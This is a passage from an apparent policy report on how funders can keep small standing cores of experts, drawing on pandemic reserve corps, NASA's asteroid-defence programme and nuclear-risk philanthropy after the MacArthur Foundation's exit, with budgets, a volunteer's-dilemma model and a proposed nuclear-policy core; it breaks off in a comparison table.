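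This may well have been the right decision. Outbreaks don't peak everywhere at once, and a nurse from a quiet town can do more good in an overwhelmed city. Hurricanes also leave most of the country's hospitals untouched. But when every hospital is full, sending a nurse to one leaves another short-staffed. A clinical reserve is therefore least useful at the height of a severe pandemic, the case that matters most to a funder worried about catastrophes.

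Double counting raises the cost of a reserve, but the reserve may still be worth funding. If three-quarters of the Ready Reserve had to stay at their ordinary jobs, each officer who could come would cost $136,000 a year instead of $34,000, which is still less than the $220,000 for a strike team officer. The reserve costs more per available officer only if fewer than about 15% can come, although this comparison ignores the strike team's speed and its work between emergencies.

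A funder can also choose reservists whose ordinary work can stop. According to a comment on Kulveit and Leech's proposal, the think tank Rethink Priorities moved five researchers to full-time work on Covid-19 in March 2020. It then kept only one of them on that work, for another six months, because the rest could do more good in their usual work. The move took no staff away from hospitals. Unless local health departments are already counting on them, disease modellers who mostly teach, retired officials and people who know how to run a supply chain would make a better pandemic reserve than intensive-care nurses. Funders could ask every candidate what their employer would want from them in a pandemic and which other rosters they have joined.

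### Who trains and directs the reserve

A reserve corps needs full-time staff to recruit members, write exercises and decide when to call people up. HHS's request for the Ready Reserve included one full-time manager for every 13 officers. ALERT had 50 candidates but no one to manage them, and it failed before holding an exercise.

Even a permanent staff may not prepare responders well. The officials who ran the National Disaster Medical System told GAO that in-person training was the most useful kind, but they could not afford as much as they wanted. In the 2019 budget year they offered 14 of their 22 courses and could not explain how they had chosen which to offer. They had planned several sessions for medical teams to practise deploying at short notice, but held none. Responders learned to put on and take off protective equipment from an online course, and the officials could not find out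 whether the course had worked until someone wore the equipment in a real emergency.

Large numbers of volunteers can hide this problem. The Medical Reserve Corps, which helps in local emergencies across the United States, has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 units. Unit leaders told GAO that their units were essential during the Covid-19 pandemic, but GAO found in 2025 that HHS lacked reliable information about the corps. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, proposes to end the corps' federal funding, even though its volunteers cost little.

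The World Health Organization's Global Health Emergency Corps, which began in 2023, does more to coordinate experts than to ensure they are available. It connects countries' own emergency workers and their leaders rather than employing a separate force. WHO and its partners supply common standards, coordination and exercises, so countries that lend each other experts do not have to improvise these in a crisis. WHO first activated the corps for the mpox outbreaks of 2024. But its experts still have jobs at home. The corps encourages each country to build up its own workforce first, which should leave more people to lend in a regional outbreak. In a pandemic that hit every country at once, most governments would presumably keep their experts.

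A small reserve would spend more on good leadership than on its reservists. Sur and Sempere's 2025 plan put the salary of a head of emergency response at $150,000 a year and the cost of three drills at $45,000. Together, these come to $9,750 per reservist for a team of 20, three times the total budget per reservist in their 2024 memo. A field that already has a standing core could avoid part of this expense, because its specialists could train the reservists and would know whom to call. Adding 50 former colleagues to such a core would cost about $160,000 a year at Sentinel's 2024 rate, or $1.7 million at the Ready Reserve's. The Ready Reserve's rate includes about 62 days of paid training a year, which is probably more than a retired epidemiologist needs and far less than a newcomer would need.

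## Asteroid defence, a field that grew from a very small core

The Ready Reserve stalled at fewer than 100 members, but NASA's asteroid defence programme, which also started small, kept growing. In 2009 NASA had about $4 million to look for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. In 2024 its budget for defending the planet against them was $297 million.

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet that comes within about 48 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. Large impacts are very rare. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) gives NASA's figures for the average interval between them. It is about 5,000 years for objects more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, and about a million years for those more than a kilometre across, which could affect the whole world.

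### From $4 million to nearly $300 million

NASA began holding workshops on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1992. Two years later a House committee asked NASA to catalogue the objects more than a kilometre across within a decade, and in 1998 NASA opened an office to coordinate the search. From 2002 to 2009 the programme received $4 million a year and funded fewer than 20 projects. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes most of the early discoveries to this period of low funding. By July 2014 astronomers had found 862 of the largest objects, about 95% of the estimated total, and NASA had spent only about $100 million since 1998.

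In 2005 Congress set NASA a much harder goal, to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not provide the money. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* points out that for the next five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. In 2010 the White House proposed a fivefold increase in the search budget.

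The risk had not changed, but the government now wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA needed to find a suitable one. The budget doubled again in 2014, when NASA was planning to move a small asteroid close to the Moon for astronauts to visit. A meteor that injured more than 1,000 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 may have helped, but the planned mission seems to explain the timing better. This is encouraging for keeping a core, since the field had a catalogue and working telescopes to offer when somebody wanted them. But the money to expand may depend on events that have little to do with the risk.

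The later figures in the table come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) and NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| US budget year | Total | Part for the NEO Surveyor telescope |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | $4 million a year | none |
| 2011–2013 | about $20 million a year | none |
| 2014 | $40 million | none |
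| 2024 | $296.7 million | $255.7 million |
| 2027 (planned in 2025) | $346.3 million | $305.5 million |
| 2028 (planned in 2025) | $81.0 million | $37.1 million |

Nearly all the recent growth in funding is for one spacecraft. Apart from that money, NASA had $41 million for asteroid defence in 2024, about the same as ten years earlier and considerably less after inflation.

NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. Many asteroids are too dark to show up well in visible light, and others approach from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't see them. Congress gave the project $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). A House committee has proposed $283.7 million for 2027 (AGU, 2026), but Congress had still not settled NASA's budget in mid-November (Smith, 2026,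 *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). NASA was still assembling the spacecraft in October (NASA, 2026).

Cutting the telescope's early funding raised its total cost. NASA expected to need $174.2 million for it in 2023 but provided $90 million. The planned launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, and the estimated total cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. RAND's proposal to spread submarine design over 20 years would have avoided much of this kind of increase, because the navy would have chosen the slower pace before signing contracts. NASA's contractors had to renegotiate their contracts, which added $136 million.

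The country also missed the 2020 goal by a long way. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the objects at least 140 metres across, up from 24% in September 2014. The 2014 audit had put the share at 10%, so these percentages depend heavily on estimates of how many objects there are. At that pace astronomers would reach 90% in the late 2040s. With NEO Surveyor, they hope to reach it around 2040, 10 to 12 years after the telescope starts work. The telescope is therefore mostly useful if transformative AI takes a long time. A funder who expected it by 2030 would be unlikely to start such a project now, but the expensive part of this one is nearly over.

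### Thirteen people and a network of telescopes

In 2014 the programme had one employee at NASA headquarters. Six people worked at the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects observations of asteroids from around the world. Another six worked at an office in NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which calculates whether any of those asteroids might hit the Earth. In 2013 these two offices cost NASA about $2.3 million, or roughly $190,000 a person.

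Such a small group can serve the whole world because computers do most of the routine work. When an astronomer reports a moving object, the Minor Planet Center's software compares it with known orbits. If it seems to be new, the centre publishes a rough orbit so that other observers can look for it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory then calculates the orbit more precisely. Its Sentry program searches the catalogue for possible impacts over the next century, and its Scout program checks newly found objects.

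At about 1:20 a.m. Eastern time on 1 January 2014, a survey team in Arizona spotted an asteroid two or three metres across. The Minor Planet Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory independently calculated that it would hit the atmosphere that day, most likely off West Africa at about 9 p.m. It did hit the atmosphere, but it was too small to endanger anyone.

NASA also pays several telescope survey teams, including those of the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, connects more than 70 observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers from about 30 countries. Most of the people involved have other work, as in a reserve corps, but they practise the necessary skill every clear night.

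The core was better at keeping the search going than at managing its growth. By 2013 the one manager at headquarters was overseeing 64 grants and contracts. He helped choose the recipients, monitored their work and approved further payments. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no fraud but thought this arrangement invited error and fraud. He sometimes used grants where contracts would have given NASA more control, partly because he had no staff to handle a contract's paperwork. NASA awarded $6.5 million to one survey even though the survey's main telescope was wearing out. The manager thought he needed at least four to six full-time posts.

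NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, partly in response to that audit. Since then the office has averaged about 4.5 full-time-equivalent staff, most of them working part-time. In May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant, with a contractor to help. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the office could not properly oversee the 42 tasks in NASA's asteroid strategy.

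A field can evidently increase its spending tenfold with few extra managers if universities and observatories are ready to use the money. But a funder that wants a core to be able to grow should probably fund a second manager before a second telescope.

### What happens if astronomers stop looking

A catalogue of orbits loses accuracy because small errors add up. If an asteroid travels at 30 kilometres a second and astronomers have its orbital period wrong by one minute, it will be 1,800 kilometres from where they expect it after one orbit. After ten, it will be 18,000 kilometres away, which is more than the width of the Earth. Passing close to a planet can make the error much larger.

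The problem is worst for new discoveries, because a few nights of observation give only a rough orbit. If nobody observes the asteroid again soon, astronomers may lose it and have to rediscover it. Asteroids they have followed for decades need much less attention. A few minutes of radar observation can also greatly improve an orbit estimate, sometimes enough to predict close approaches up to 400 years ahead.

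If the search stopped, the catalogue would stay nearly as complete as it is now, since few large asteroids move into near-Earth orbits in a human lifetime. But it would stop improving, and nobody would get warnings about small asteroids heading for Earth. Even now the surveys miss some. In July 2019 astronomers found an asteroid at least 60 metres across on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. In 2020 they found another of similar or larger size only after it had passed.

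Pausing the search for large asteroids for ten years would carry a fairly small risk. If an asteroid more than 140 metres across hits Earth once every 5,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in any ten-year period is 0.2%. Astronomers have already found about 45% of these asteroids, so the chance of an impact by an unknown one is about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. The risk added by pausing is lower still, because ten more years of searching would not find all the rest. Impacts by objects more than 30 metres across are more likely, with a chance of perhaps 2–4% in ten years. For these smaller objects, the main benefit of a survey is time to evacuate.

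A funder that had to cut this field could therefore suspend new deflection missions first, then most studies of what asteroids are made of, and then part of the search. It should keep the Minor Planet Center, the impact calculations and enough telescope time to follow recent discoveries. Searching without follow-up would waste money, because astronomers would lose the objects they found.

NASA has shown that it can shut down one part of the system and restart it. In February 2011 it put its WISE space telescope into hibernation after the telescope finished surveying the sky for stars and galaxies. In late 2013 NASA restarted it to look for asteroids. The telescope worked until August 2024, discovering 215 near-Earth objects and measuring more than 3,000. This is as close as any of these cases comes to a laid-up ship, but the restart worked because the telescope was still in orbit and people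 elsewhere in NASA still knew how to operate it.

The ground telescopes need more continuing support. Those NASA uses for its surveys are more than 21 years old on average, and manufacturers no longer make some of the spare parts. Managers at the Catalina Sky Survey told the auditors that many of its small staff may soon retire, and that its grants are not set up to pay for training their successors.

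### DART

Finding an asteroid is much more useful if someone can push it away. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the crash shortened this by about 33 minutes, or nearly 5%. NASA said beforehand that a change of 73 seconds would count as a success.

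NASA approved the preliminary design in June 2017, and the spacecraft hit the asteroid just over five years later. The asteroid programme could not have built the spacecraft alone. A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built it, having recently finished several others and wanting a new project for its engineers. Britain's submarine designers had no comparable organisation to share staff with when their work ran out.

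Five years is quick for a space mission but could be too slow in an emergency. A spacecraft that changes an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second would move it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth, and the change in its orbit would usually increase that distance. With one year's warning, the push would have to be ten times as strong. The catalogue provides the extra years of warning, which is a good reason to protect it before the deflection programme.

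DART is only one test. Another asteroid might be larger, or loose enough to break up, and nobody has yet used the method on one that was heading for Earth.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In late December 2024, the NASA-funded telescope system ATLAS discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across. Sentry soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. In January the estimated chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA's rules require it to alert the rest of the US government. As coordinator of the warning network, NASA also notified the United Nations.

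The estimated chance of impact reached about 3% in February, but further observations brought it close to zero before the end of the month. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) notes that small impact odds are not unusual for newly discovered objects.

Better data first raised the estimated chance of an impact and then ruled one out, because new observations narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could pass. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes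 the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

Astronomers took longer to determine whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. In mid-2025, after it had faded from view, they still gave it about a 4% chance of doing so in 2032. A lunar impact would not endanger people on the ground, but the case shows how an estimate stays unchanged when nobody can make new observations.

The response worked well without a large emergency staff. Telescopes that search the sky every night found the asteroid, existing software flagged it, and astronomers with other jobs measured its position. NASA had no official procedure for such warnings in 2014 but wrote one in the following years, and it has held five joint exercises with other agencies since 2013. However, the response tested only warning, because no government had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city.

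### The price of borrowing from astronomy

Asteroid defence is cheap partly because astronomy budgets cover much of what it needs. Universities train astronomers whether or not anyone is worried about impacts. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile, which the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund, will find many near-Earth objects while it surveys the southern sky. Together with NEO Surveyor, it should increase the number of detections about tenfold.

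Those detections still need follow-up observations. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA and the National Science Foundation had not planned well enough for the older telescopes that could make them. The main American radar for studying asteroids, at Goldstone in California, belongs to the network that communicates with distant spacecraft. Because it shares time with that work, it can observe only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year. Goldstone's largest antenna was due to close for two years of maintenance from 2026. The other major radar, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020 after poor maintenance.

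Asteroid defence has also had trouble competing with related science for money. Scientists tend to prefer missions that answer questions about the solar system, and NEO Surveyor's purpose is practical. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told Congress that NASA missed its 2020 goal because it lacked sensitive enough telescopes, according to Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*.

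Cuts to the larger field can hurt the core even if the core keeps its own budget. For 2027 the White House requested 46% less for NASA's science programmes than Congress had approved for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* counted 53 science missions that would probably end. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reported that a NASA official was asked at a 2025 hearing what would happen if the Ames Research Center closed. Ames has the team that estimates how much damage an asteroid would do. So far the committees in both chambers have rejected the deepest cuts. A funder who keeps a core inside a larger field should watch the larger field's budget too.

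### Why thirteen people would not be enough elsewhere

Like asteroid defence, pandemic preparedness can draw on people trained outside the field. Hospitals, universities and drug companies train doctors and virologists, and ordinary outbreaks give some of them practice. Nuclear-risk research has fewer such people to draw on. Seismologists who study earthquakes can also detect underground nuclear tests, but few civilian jobs teach anyone how a government would handle a nuclear crisis.

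The other advantages are rarer. Asteroids follow fixed physical laws, so a good orbit calculated in 2010 is still a useful starting point in 2026. Viruses evolve, and someone designing a biological weapon could choose one that existing vaccines don't stop. Governments build new nuclear weapons and change their plans for using them, sometimes in response to each other. A core in biosecurity or nuclear risk has to keep learning to stay current, and no program can calculate the chance of a nuclear war in 2032 the way Sentry calculates the chance of an asteroid impact.

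Asteroid data are also public, so an amateur in one country can correct a professional in another. But governments sometimes hide outbreaks, some pathogen research is too dangerous to publish, and most of what matters about nuclear forces is secret. Specialists in biological and nuclear risk depend much more on personal contacts, which a shared database can't preserve.

No government wants an asteroid to hit the Earth, and countries can share observations through the warning network without accusing each other of anything. UNMOVIC, by contrast, lost its mandate partly because powerful governments disagreed about its purpose. A nuclear-policy core would need to keep paying people to meet officials and follow changes in weapons and strategy, because its knowledge would go out of date even if no staff left.

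## Nuclear-risk research after the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding it

A nuclear-policy core needs money every year, some of it from outside government. For decades one of the largest private donors was the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that had funded work on international security since 1984. In February 2021 it announced it would stop funding nuclear work. Its decision is the closest case to the choice facing a donor who expects AI soon, because a private funder closed a whole programme while the danger it addressed was, by most accounts, growing.

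### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its four "big bets", large programmes with a time limit and a review halfway through. It wanted governments to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stocks. It hoped for a stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030.

*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the programme for the foundation. By June 2020 MacArthur had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. The evaluators found that grantees had produced plenty of credible research, kept experts and officials from rival countries talking, and influenced a few national decisions. But the United States had withdrawn from three major agreements, and the evaluators saw no clear path from the grants to a stable treaty system by 2025,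 let alone a global agreement.

MacArthur decided to leave the field at the end of 2020, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation could not see how to reach its goals in time. AI timelines were not among its stated reasons.

In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association was puzzled that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped its funding rather than choose a more achievable nuclear goal. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for the charity Founders Pledge, thought internal politics and changing priorities had influenced the decision more than the programme's results had.

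In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms-control writer Michael Krepon pointed out that no country had tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere for over forty years, and that no new country had acquired one for about twenty. He argued that people had come to take these successes for granted and had forgotten how much work they required. It is hard to know how much credit grantees deserve, but in any preventive field, a programme that keeps things from getting worse produces few visible results for a five-year review. A funder who judges a core by the treaties it wins will probably close it. A better test is whether the core could still staff a negotiation or advise a government in a crisis.

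### How it spent its last $30 million

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a three-year exit programme. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) divides nearly $26 million of this into four parts. The largest, $12.8 million, went to ten "anchor" organisations that the rest of the field relied on. Another $5.5 million was for bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million for research challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million for work on the security risks of building more nuclear power stations.

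Half the money went to new people and new subjects, an odd choice for a field about to lose its main funder. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The deterrence research had only two years, too little to produce much rigorous work. MacArthur had a reason for trying, since the same people had led the field for decades and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. Still, a departing funder should be wary of recruiting people into jobs it won't be there to fund.

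The anchor grants did better. They averaged $1.28 million per organisation, and recipients could spend the money flexibly over several years. Nearly half of the recipients found some replacement funding before the programme ended, although it could have been a small fraction of what they were losing. Another good idea was one grantee's proposal to put its final award into an endowment that would permanently fund a nuclear policy fellowship.

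MacArthur's staff closed the programme earlier than they had originally intended. They concluded that a funder should have a concrete plan from the start for ending a programme, and be clear about it.

### How much private money was left

The most complete record of private grants in this field is the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database run by a funders' association and a research organisation. The totals below come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, a question on a forecasting site that quotes the database.

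| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The total fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had announced its exit, so the exit cannot explain that decline. Large multi-year grants may exaggerate the peak, and donors may have reported some 2021 grants late. In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Todd (2024) attributes a fall from $50 million to $30 million a year to MacArthur's withdrawal. That fall looks a lot like the one from 2019 to 2020, when MacArthur was still making grants.

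*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives a better estimate of what the field stood to lose. Alexandra Toma ran the funders' association that helps produce the database. From 2014 to 2020, private donors gave an average of about $47 million a year, including about $15 million, or roughly a third, from MacArthur.

The Hewlett Foundation left the field before MacArthur did, winding down its nuclear security programme in about 2014 after spending $24.7 million over seven years. When a field has few large donors, each departure makes it more dependent on the rest.

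The main response to MacArthur's exit came four years after the announcement. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Carnegie, by then the largest private donor in the field, promised up to $4 million over two years. The other funders were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors), the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, told Axios (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025) that people might look back on the fund as the moment the field revived.

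The sums are small compared with what MacArthur used to give. If the consortium spends everything in two years, donors other than Carnegie will contribute about $3 million a year, or a fifth of MacArthur's annual average.

The consortium made its first awards in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, with total funding of $5.44 million. On the same day, Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced grants to 20 organisations. About $3 million of Carnegie's money went to consortium projects, so the two announcements together cover $10.7 million when that overlap is counted once. Founders Pledge is listed as a supporter of only one project, and its share was $40,000.

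Carnegie's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) followed in April, and the consortium's members now include the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. The consortium asks for innovative projects that could plausibly lower risk. Those criteria are sensible for choosing new work but poorly suited to paying someone to keep a database up to date or to stay in touch with Russian officials for ten years.

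### What happened to the people

At the time, Toma had "very high confidence" that the withdrawal would cause a massive and possibly irreversible brain drain, and Todd wrote that people with decades of experience would no longer be able to find jobs.

The evidence so far suggests a milder outcome, but it is rather limited. MacArthur's evaluators relied mainly on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. A couple of the anchor organisations thought they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. Some of these organisations had probably not finished spending their last grants, so the interviews could easily have missed later cuts.

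The direct losses are clearer for individual organisations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington told supporters that it was losing its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. Toma reported in 2022 that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. She named both among the field's most creative groups. A merger can save money without losing much expertise. These examples don't provide a count of closures or lost jobs, so they neither confirm nor refute the predicted brain drain.

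If recent entrants did leave before their seniors, the damage may take years to appear. The field would look healthy from outside, as Electric Boat's ageing engineering staff did, until its well-known experts retired with few people trained to replace them.

The large number of applications to the consortium suggests that many people still want to do this work. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of them. Cotra thought biosecurity was short of people more than money, but nuclear-risk research seems to have the opposite problem. However, people can apply without specialist skills, such as interpreting satellite images of a missile base, so the number of applicants is weak evidence of how many specialists are left.

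Some losses may also have been good for the field. Toma notes that donors can keep a weak organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of loyalty or inertia. A donor who advised others on the field in 2020 heard from a minority of experts that some "creative destruction" might make room for better ideas. A standing core should therefore preserve particular skills and relationships, though the organisations that now house them may not be the best place for them.

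### When every funder counts on another

MacArthur hoped that other donors would start funding the field. Its managing director told Inside Philanthropy (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*) that the foundation was ready to help them understand it. A donor leaving pandemic preparedness because of AI might similarly assume that the field is important enough for somebody else to keep its best people employed.

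In June 2022 this seemed to be working. Longview expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma put the eventual funding gap at $5 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives an earlier estimate of over $7 million, which also accounted for Longview's entry into the field.

But the expected $10 million depended on the Future Fund, a charity financed by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. Longview had already hired its nuclear team, and was left with around $500,000 to give away in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, had meanwhile raised its standards for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is meant to help when a major donor leaves an important field, paid $2,000 for Toma's analysis of the problem. The fund was then worth only about $2 million,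 so it could not have done much more.

Each of these decisions was reasonable, but together they left most of the gap unfilled. The difficulty would remain even if no donor had gone bankrupt. Suppose n funders each value a core at v, any one of them could pay its full cost c, and they decide separately. They face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, in which each would pay if it knew the others would not, but would prefer that someone else paid.

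Let p be the chance that a given funder refuses. A funder who pays gets v − c for certain. A funder who refuses gets v if at least one of the others pays, which has a probability of 1 − p^(n−1). If all the funders behave alike, they settle where the two choices are equally good:

v − c = v × (1 − p^(n−1)), so p^(n−1) = c/v

The chance that all n funders refuse is p^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). If the core is worth four times its cost, that chance is about 6% with two funders and about 18% with five, and it approaches 25% as the number of funders grows. More potential donors make the core less safe because each has more reason to think that another will step in.

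Communication between funders solves the problem in the model, but it was not enough here, even though the nuclear funders have had a working group for years. MacArthur planned to end its funding in 2023, and the consortium made its first awards in 2026. Everyone knew about Longview's plans, and estimates of the funding gap included the planned money as if it were already secured. A departing funder could ask for a signed commitment that states an amount and a number of years, and keep funding the core until the new money arrives.

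### What governments already cover

A stronger reason for leaving is that governments employ far more nuclear specialists than foundations do. Toma cites American government spending of $63.4 billion a year in this area, most of it on the weapons themselves. One commenter on Todd's post estimated total spending on reducing nuclear risk at about $4 billion a year. On that estimate, losing all private funding would cut the total by only about 1.2%.

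That is a good argument against funding work that weapons laboratories or defence ministries already do, but it is weaker for work that their official status prevents them from doing. When two governments stop speaking, their officials usually have to stop too, but retired officials and scientists can still meet. Carnegie gave the US National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for unofficial talks with Russians. The consortium gave $440,000 to Inter Mediate, a mediation charity, to strengthen crisis channels between several pairs of rivals, including India and Pakistan.

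Independent researchers also publish information that governments keep secret. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Intelligence agencies will keep counting Russian warheads, but legislators, journalists and smaller countries depend on public estimates. One consortium grant pays the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, a London organisation, $473,500 to estimate China's nuclear programme from open sources.

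Officials can rarely publish a case against their own government's policy. In the early 1990s MacArthur's grantees, working with Russian colleagues, helped create the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons and nuclear materials. This work is the best example of an outside group having an idea ready when a government suddenly needed one.

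An independent core can be ignored even when it is right, as the UN's weapons inspectors were. MacArthur's 2020 evaluators found that grantees had trouble influencing top officials, and that civil society could do little beyond giving advice and arranging conversations while political leaders were uninterested.

Governments may also be losing their core. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the loss of an agency and of the trained staff, routines and professional relationships that a government needs before it can negotiate. In October, Andrea Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that the United States was restricting money for two leading international agencies that its own State Department considers valuable. A donor who relies on governments to maintain the core therefore risks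 losing it, as does one who relies on other foundations.

In *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, Evangelista (2025) describes a golden age of foundation support in the 1970s and 1980s, a decline after the Cold War and a revival of interest after the attacks of September 2001. Funding seems to return when people are frightened, and by then it may be too late to train anyone.

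### What a deliberate core would contain

MacArthur chose ten organisations to preserve. A funder designing a core from scratch would start with the skills, records and contacts that nobody else is paid to keep. The design below is rough and untested.

| Part of the core | What it would keep | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenals and materials | Public estimates of every country's warheads, plutonium and enriched uranium | 4 | $1 million |
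| Verification | Methods for checking warheads and treaty limits, and records of past inspections | 3 | $750,000 |
| Crises and escalation | Specialists on Russia, China, South Asia and Korea, with contacts in each | 4 | $1 million |
| Effects of nuclear war | Models of fires, climate and food supply | 3 | $750,000 |
| Treaty law and history | Negotiating records and declassified papers | 2 | $500,000 |
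| Management | A roster of former officials and researchers, with yearly checks on who is available | 2 | $500,000 |
| Unofficial talks | One series each for the US and Russia, the US and China, and India and Pakistan | – | $1.05 million |
| Fellowships and data | A few trainees, satellite images and translation | – | $600,000 |
| Total | | 18 | $6.15 million |

Staff are assumed to cost $250,000 each, including overheads. NASA's two small asteroid offices cost about $190,000 per person in 2013, or roughly $250,000 today. Each series of talks is budgeted at $350,000, the size of Carnegie's grant for the American-Russian series, on the cautious assumption that the grant lasts one year. The fellowships would cost about as much as Carnegie's $320,000 grant to the Scoville Peace Fellowship, which trains newcomers to the field, and the rest of that row is a guess. If staff cost $150,000 each and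 the grants for talks last two years, the total falls to about $3.8 million. If staff cost $350,000 each, it rises to about $8 million.

A team of four is realistic for estimating the world's nuclear arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) acknowledges four members of the federation's Nuclear Information Project, whose estimates are among the most widely used. A team of two for treaty history is close to the minimum, since one resignation would halve it.

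Work on the effects of nuclear war is the easiest part to overlook because it falls between several fields. One small organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), studies how to feed people if smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. It researches seaweed, crops that tolerate cold, and factories that could turn wood or natural gas into food, among other subjects. These researchers have few other employers, because arms-control groups concentrate on preventing a war and food companies have no market for a plan to survive one. Before leaving, a funder should ask a group like ALLFED which people it could not replace and what it would cost to keep only them, since the group's ordinary budget doesn't show this.

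A core of this size would cost about 13% of what private donors gave in an average year before MacArthur left. The foundation's final $30 million could have funded it for almost five years, until about the time of the consortium's first awards. But most of the organisations that received exit grants would have got nothing, and MacArthur would have had to tell people it had supported for decades that they were not essential.

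Carnegie and the consortium already pay for much of this core through separate project grants. A new donor could find out which of those grants are about to end and offer permanent salaries for the few most important posts. Money meant for AI could also cover some of the cost. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned mainly with AI, paid for *Converging Risks*, which drew on the federation's nuclear team to study AI and global security. Such grants keep specialists employed, but a nuclear team that depends on them may have less time for the warhead counts.

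## How small a core can be, and what AI tools change

A core of 18 nuclear-policy specialists is much smaller than Britain's group of 200 submarine designers but slightly larger than the group of 13 people who ran the central offices of NASA's asteroid programme in 2014. The table compares the seven cases, using one example for each case that covered several.

| Case | Core | Share of full strength | Yearly cost | Years of waiting | Called on? | Result |
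|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine designers | About 200 (an estimate; number actually kept unknown) | 27% | £15 million | 1–2 | Yes, for a new missile submarine | Design went ahead; effect of the core unknown |
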